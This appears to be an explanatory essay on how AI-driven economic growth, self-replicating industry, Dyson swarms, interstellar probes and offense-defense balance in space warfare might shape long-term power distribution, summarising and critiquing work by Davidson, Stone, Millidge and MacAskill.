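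Horowitz says of the war in Ukraine that "quantity generally sets the odds", according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, though he adds that history has many examples of smaller, better-trained armies. AI could make such armies rarer by spreading their skills, but governments would still have to decide how far to trust it. McCauley observes that Chinese military writers keep insisting on human judgement, which could limit what China's autonomous weapons do. In an American exercise in 2025, officers approved AI-assisted strikes in under 30 seconds, Freethink reports. At that speed, one officer who had to approve each attack separately could take up to 50 minutes to release a swarm of 100 drones, while an enemy that didn't require separate approvals could release the same swarm at once.

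## Growth, unclaimed resources and the limits of technology

Comparisons like the one between the United States and China take each side's resources as given, but those resources could change a great deal before technology saturates. One country might grow much faster than the others or claim resources that nobody owns yet. It would then reach the end of technological progress with a large advantage, possibly without having had to fight for it.

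### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays the same. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world that if AI could do all mental and physical work, a bigger economy might grow faster than a smaller one with the same technology. A country could turn its output into more workers by building chips and robots, and those workers would produce still more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

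His equation for this kind of growth is

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. An economy's growth rate is then always *k* times its output. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40 units of output, *t* is in years, and *k* is 0.001 for both. The larger one starts out growing at 6 percent a year and the smaller at 4 percent, and the gap widens from there:

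| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 2.25 |
| 12.5 | 240 | 80 | 3 |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

After 15 years the larger country's share of output has risen from 60 to 86 percent, only because it started bigger. The equation can't hold for long, since it gives the larger country infinite output before the end of year 17. It is a guess about how growth might behave for a while, and no law of physics or economics requires it.

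Davidson leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader. In this example, they would have to decide early. If conquest takes a three-to-one advantage, the smaller country is safe for twelve and a half years, but two and a half years later it is outmatched six to one. A government that saw this coming would have a strong reason to attack or sabotage its rival while it still could.

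Trade makes it harder for one country to pull ahead, because each country's growth then depends on the output of everyone it trades with. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it started with 25 units and grew alone, while the other countries started with 75 and traded with each other, they would reach 750 units in year 12 and the United States would reach 36. Davidson argues that a country or group of allies needs to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States alone would have roughly 70 percent of world output.

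No country can make everything it needs, however. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Davidson supposes that cutting off trade would reduce everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and he thinks it might accept a brief loss in exchange for lasting dominance. The length of the loss would depend on the speed of growth. With the numbers above, a country that fell from 60 units to 20 would need 33 years to get back to 60. If output doubled every year, it would need less than two. The assumption that everyone would lose equally also favors the leader, which might lack the input that is hardest to replace. Davidson suggests that a leader could reduce its losses by gradually separating its economy from those of its rivals.

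He takes copying more seriously. Countries behind the leader can adopt its discoveries, as Japan and China did when they grew much faster than the United States in the twentieth century. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, even though those sales would make the leader richer. AI would also be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are outside the United States. An American AI might direct workers in German factories to build robots, which would then be in Germany and could build more robots there.

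Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks allied democracies might make that effort by extending their current controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power might also do it, using obedient AI to run the government and the economy.

Outgrowing the world could also set a dangerous precedent. If 100 people have equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can trade only with each other and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first 51. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold allies together, and that if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

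### Machines that build machines

The argument also depends on how fast machines can build more machines. Writers on AI call a runaway version of this process an industrial explosion. Robots would build factories, which would build more robots, and each generation would be cheaper and quicker to make. Davidson estimates that the number of factories and robots would at first double about once a year, and might double in weeks with the best possible technology.

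Davidson considers an extreme case in which a single company tries to outgrow the world. It has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots, while everyone else has $400 trillion. If the company's machines double every month, it has more than $500 trillion after nine months. If they double only once a year, it has $1.7 trillion by then, and its competitors may have caught up in AI. Davidson thinks such a takeover is unlikely but possible. Nobody has yet built a factory that can copy itself without human help, so any estimate of the doubling time is largely guesswork.

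A country that outgrew all others could still lose its technological advantage once technology stopped improving. Suppose the leader controls 60 units of land, energy and materials and its rival controls 40. The leader gets 10 units of output per unit of resources and the rival gets 2.5, so they produce 600 and 100. If the best possible technology would yield 100 units of output per unit of resources, the leader will reach that limit first, but its rival can copy the technology. They then produce 6,000 and 4,000, so the ratio of their output falls from 6 to 1.5, the same as the ratio of their resources.

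Now suppose the leader claims 900 of 1,000 new units of resources while it is ahead, and its rival gets the other 100. When both have the best technology, they produce 96,000 and 14,000. The leader's advantage is almost seven to one, and its rival can't reduce it by copying technology. To keep its advantage, a leader therefore has to turn its lead in technology into a lead in resources before the technology stops improving. Few valuable resources on Earth are still unclaimed, but less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

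### The race for sunlight

A Dyson swarm is a large number of solar collectors in orbit around the sun. A swarm that caught a thousandth of the sun's light would collect more than a million times the energy that reaches Earth. Davidson asks whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of this energy, but leaves the question open. If every country took a share in proportion to its output, expansion into space would leave the countries' shares unchanged but could make them permanent.

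Jordan Stone argues in *3 stages of competition for the long term future* (2025) that one builder could end up with nearly everything. Stone relies partly on a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which machines take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into collectors. Each new collector powers more mining, so the machines dig up 99 percent of the material in the last 4 of 31 years. In Stone's own version, the collectors cover about 80 times their original area after four years. A rival that noticed only then would have to spend $40 billion to match a project that began with $500 million.

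The arithmetic is correct for anything that doubles every seven or eight months, but it is much less clear that anyone could get four years ahead. Stone thinks a builder might pass the project off as asteroid mining, or work on the far side of the sun, but gives this only a 20 percent chance of working, and even then not for long. A reader of the post replied that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that developing it quickly would take a programme larger than Apollo, which nobody could hide. Another reader argued that every country with self-copying machines would start expanding at once, because waiting even a year would be disastrous. Stone answered that a country far behind the leader could still overtake it by investing hugely in space, or starting there early, instead of building up its economy on Earth.

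The same reader questioned Stone's estimate that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years to build. If an initial colony of a billion kilograms doubled every month, it would reach roughly the mass of Mercury in about four years, ignoring problems such as getting rid of heat. Stone agreed that the 20-to-60-year estimate was subjective. Faster doubling makes a head start more valuable. A side with a one-year lead would have a swarm about three times as large as its rival's if swarms double every seven or eight months, and about 4,000 times as large if they double every month.

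Davidson, who also commented on the post, suspected that Earth had so much room for growth that one country could win before anyone needed to go into space. Stone replied that space might give the first mover advantages of its own, such as a way to shut rivals out, but accepted that the contest there might not matter very much. Stone guesses that the contest on Earth will settle about 70 percent of the long-term future and the contest for the sun about 30 percent.

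The law does little to prevent such a race. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim sovereignty over anything in space, but an American law of 2015 lets companies own what they mine there. Two owners of swarms could also conflict without breaking any rule, since either could move its collectors closer to the sun and shade the other's. Stone expects a race towards the sun until the collectors get too hot to work. If both sides had the same technology, they would reach that limit at the same distance.

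### Reaching other stars first

A civilization with a Dyson swarm would need little of its available energy to send machines to other stars and even other galaxies. In *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026), AI researcher Beren Millidge describes probes that would each weigh about 50 tonnes, most of it shielding, and travel at 90 percent of the speed of light. On arrival, each probe would build copies of itself and then an industry. Launching one would take about 6 × 10²¹ joules, which is roughly ten years of the world's present energy use but less than a ten-thousandth of a second of the sun's output. Launching a trillion would take about six months of the sun's output.

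Those energy figures follow from known physics, but whether a probe could work at all is an engineering guess. Its electronics would have to survive for up to billions of years, and at that speed a speck of dust would hit with the energy of a bomb. Millidge suggests sending 100 to 1,000 probes to each galaxy because most would probably fail.

If two rivals on Earth had equally fast probes and one started launching a century before the other, its probes would reach every star a century earlier. Stone guesses that a new arrival could build a basic Dyson swarm in about 20 years, so the first rival would be well established at every star by the time the second rival's probes arrived. A century's lead could therefore give the first rival the whole galaxy, even with equal technology.

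But a faster probe can make up for a late start. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A probe at 99 percent of the speed of light would get there about 250,000 years sooner than one at 90 percent. The faster probe would take nearly five times as much energy per kilogram to launch and would need more shielding. A richer rival might therefore reach distant galaxies first even if it started thousands of years late, provided the poorer one lacked the resources to match its speed.

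### War between two galaxies

In an essay that Wiblin retells for 80,000 Hours, Millidge analyses a hypothetical war between two civilisations that have finished expanding. One occupies the Milky Way and the other Andromeda. Each can use the energy of every star in its galaxy, and neither has anything useful left to invent. Nobody can travel faster than light. Millidge considers three kinds of weapon and concludes that a prepared defender has a large advantage against all of them.

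Lasers are the most frightening because no light can arrive ahead of the beam to give warning. Wiblin puts the combined power of a whole galaxy's lasers at 10³⁵ watts, enough to blow Earth apart in a few thousandths of a second.

The attacker sees each target where it was 2.5 million years ago, and its beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. It can still hit stars and planets because they move predictably enough. But if a space habitat changes its speed by one metre per second, a slow walking pace, just after the light that the attacker sees has left it, it will be about 160 billion kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrives. That is about 1,000 times the distance from Earth to the sun. Millidge's defender therefore takes its stars apart for fuel and lives in billions of habitats that change course at random.

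Critics have found mistakes in the physics of these lasers. A beam spreads out even in empty space, and the spot it makes has a width of roughly

1.22 × *λL*/*D*,

where *λ* is the wavelength of the light, *L* the distance and *D* the width of the laser. For infrared light with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, hitting a spot a few hundred kilometres wide in Andromeda would take a laser about 100 million kilometres wide, or a set of smaller ones spread over that distance and working together. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review of Millidge's essay, points out that his figure of about 1,000 kilometres is far too small. The review's own figure is at least 1,000 times too large.

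*The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026) concludes that lasers would be ineffective at this distance, but this rests on an arithmetic error that makes the spot from a one-kilometre laser 1,000 times too wide and the beam a million times too weak. Even a 1,000-kilometre laser, with a spot tens of millions of kilometres wide, would break Earth apart within a day if it carried the full 10³⁵ watts. Beam spreading therefore makes the lasers harder to build but does not protect planets, so the defender's safety still depends on moving.

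The review also rejects Millidge's idea of hiding valuable equipment behind a black hole, because the black hole's gravity would bend light around it and focus the light on the far side. It adds that the defender can't make itself invisible by scattering its habitats, because they would give off as much heat as clustered ones. That is right, but the attacker would see the habitats where they were 2.5 million years ago.

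### Projectiles and the problem of numbers

Projectiles can solve the problem of old information by looking for targets as they approach and adjusting their course. They need no explosives, because each kilogram of an object moving at 90 percent of the speed of light carries as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb releases. But a projectile at that speed arrives up to 280,000 years after the light from its launch, which gives the defender time to prepare if it sees the launch. The defender could also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. Heating one side with a laser would blast off some of the surface and push the projectile off course, and space is so empty that it would then probably hit nothing.

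The review objects that this push would take far more energy than Millidge implies. Its example is a million-tonne projectile heading for a target 100 kilometres across and one light-hour away. The defender has about 4,000 seconds to move the target 100 kilometres sideways, which requires a speed of 25 metres per second. The review estimates that this would take about 10²⁰ joules. Launching the projectile took about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker has still used a million times as much energy as the defender.

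The defender has 4,000 seconds only if it is already tracking the projectile. If it first sees the projectile at that distance, it has only about 400 seconds, because the projectile follows closely behind its own light. It must then push the projectile much harder. But even if this took 100 times as much energy, the attacker would still have used about 10,000 times as much as the defender. A projectile with engines could also steer back, so the defender would have to push harder than the engines could correct, and nobody can say how good those engines would be.

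An attacker could respond by sending more projectiles than the defences can handle. Suppose both galaxies have the same output, and the attacker uses 1 percent of its output on projectiles for a million years, launching the early ones at lower speeds so that they all arrive on the same day. Those projectiles represent 10,000 years of output. Even if the defender uses its entire output that day to deflect them, that is only 1/365 of a year's worth. The attacker has used more than three million times as many resources as the defender, which is enough to overwhelm the defences even if deflecting a projectile takes only a millionth of the resources used to send it.

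If the same projectiles arrived over a century, the defender could stop them all with 0.01% of its output, so the result depends more on their timing than on their total number. The defender could store energy in advance, scatter dust in the projectiles' path, or build lasers far outside its galaxy to intercept them earlier. It might also notice the slower projectiles more than a million years ahead and launch its own. The published arguments show that an attack would take enormous resources, but not that sheer numbers could never succeed, so they don't settle who would win.

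### Taking territory

Lasers and projectiles can only destroy, so an attacker that wants to gain anything from the war has to send ships that stop. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that stopping is very hard because the ships have to carry fuel for braking. If a ship arrives at 90 percent of the speed of light and its exhaust leaves the engine at 10 percent of the speed of light, it has to start braking with about 2.5 million tonnes of ship and fuel for each tonne that reaches the destination.

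Millidge later gave up this assumption. In his notes on colonisation, probes brake with a magnetic sail, a large magnetic field that drags against the thin gas between galaxies and uses no fuel. The anonymous review makes the same correction. A magnetic sail works well at very high speeds but poorly at low ones, so the ship would still need another engine for the last part of the braking, but it would no longer need the 2.5 million tonnes.

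The other half of Millidge's argument still holds. As drag slowed the ship, it would heat the gas, and the glow would be visible for thousands of years. The ship would then arrive among defenders who had all their industry with them, while its own supplies were millions of years away. Small self-copying probes would have a better chance than a fleet, because a single survivor could build an army from local material. The defender would therefore have to find nearly every probe and keep searching during a bombardment.

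The energy of projectiles, the delay of light and the spreading of beams are matters of physics that better engineering can't change. The rest of Millidge's argument depends on guesses about behaviour. A civilisation would have to give up the convenience of living around stars, maintain defences for millions of years without an attack, and stay united across a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide. According to the review, Millidge also made the two sides equal from the start. We can therefore learn little from his analysis about how large an advantage in resources an attacker would need.

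The conclusion reverses if people are not dispersed. In *Colder wars*, Branwen (2009) argued that attackers would have the advantage in space because they could throw asteroids at a planet from any direction. The planet could not be fortified against this, and the survivors might not know whom to strike back at. Branwen and Millidge can both be right, since Branwen imagines people living on planets and Millidge imagines people who have left them. Wiblin draws the same distinction and describes humanity today as about as vulnerable as a civilisation can be.

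Dispersal already exists on a small scale in orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in space towards defence. An enemy could once have crippled a country's communications by destroying a few large satellites, but it would have to destroy a great many of Starlink's to do the same.

### Would the first division last for ever?

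Defence has had the advantage before, but never permanently. Castles protected their owners until cannon could knock them down, and trenches held until armies learned to break through them. William MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay on path-dependence that the advantage could become permanent at technological maturity, because there would be no new weapons left to invent. If star systems were then much easier to defend than to attack, whoever held them could keep them indefinitely. Owners might sell some or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one.

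How people divided the stars would therefore matter a great deal. If everyone could keep the stars they reached first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would own almost everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill warns that even a carefully designed system could turn out badly, and its mistakes would be just as permanent. He also thinks the decision could come surprisingly soon after AI starts speeding up technological progress.

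On this view, resources matter before technological maturity, when a richer or faster-growing power claims more of what is still free. At maturity they do not decide who wins wars, because hardly anyone attacks. A power that had claimed only one star would be safe from a neighbour with a thousand.

That last step needs an extremely large defensive advantage, which the estimates don't support. Stone guesses that a star system could hold off an attack using between a fifth and a twentieth of the resources the attacker uses. An owner of one star could then resist an owner of four, but not an owner of a thousand who was willing to use more than 2 percent of its resources. To be safe, the smaller owner would need something else, such as allies, a way to retaliate, or enough distance to keep most of its neighbour's forces away.

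Because of the distances between galaxies, a civilisation could own most of the galaxies within reach and still be unable to use the great majority of their resources against a rival near its home. The universe is expanding ever faster, so a probe could reach some galaxies from which nothing could ever come back. Millidge estimates that a civilisation whose probes travelled at 90 percent of the speed of light could reach galaxies up to about 15 billion light-years away. But it could usefully bring energy home only from those within about 5 billion light-years, which contain between 1 and 8 percent of the energy in all the galaxies it could settle. These estimates depend on the current understanding of cosmology being right.
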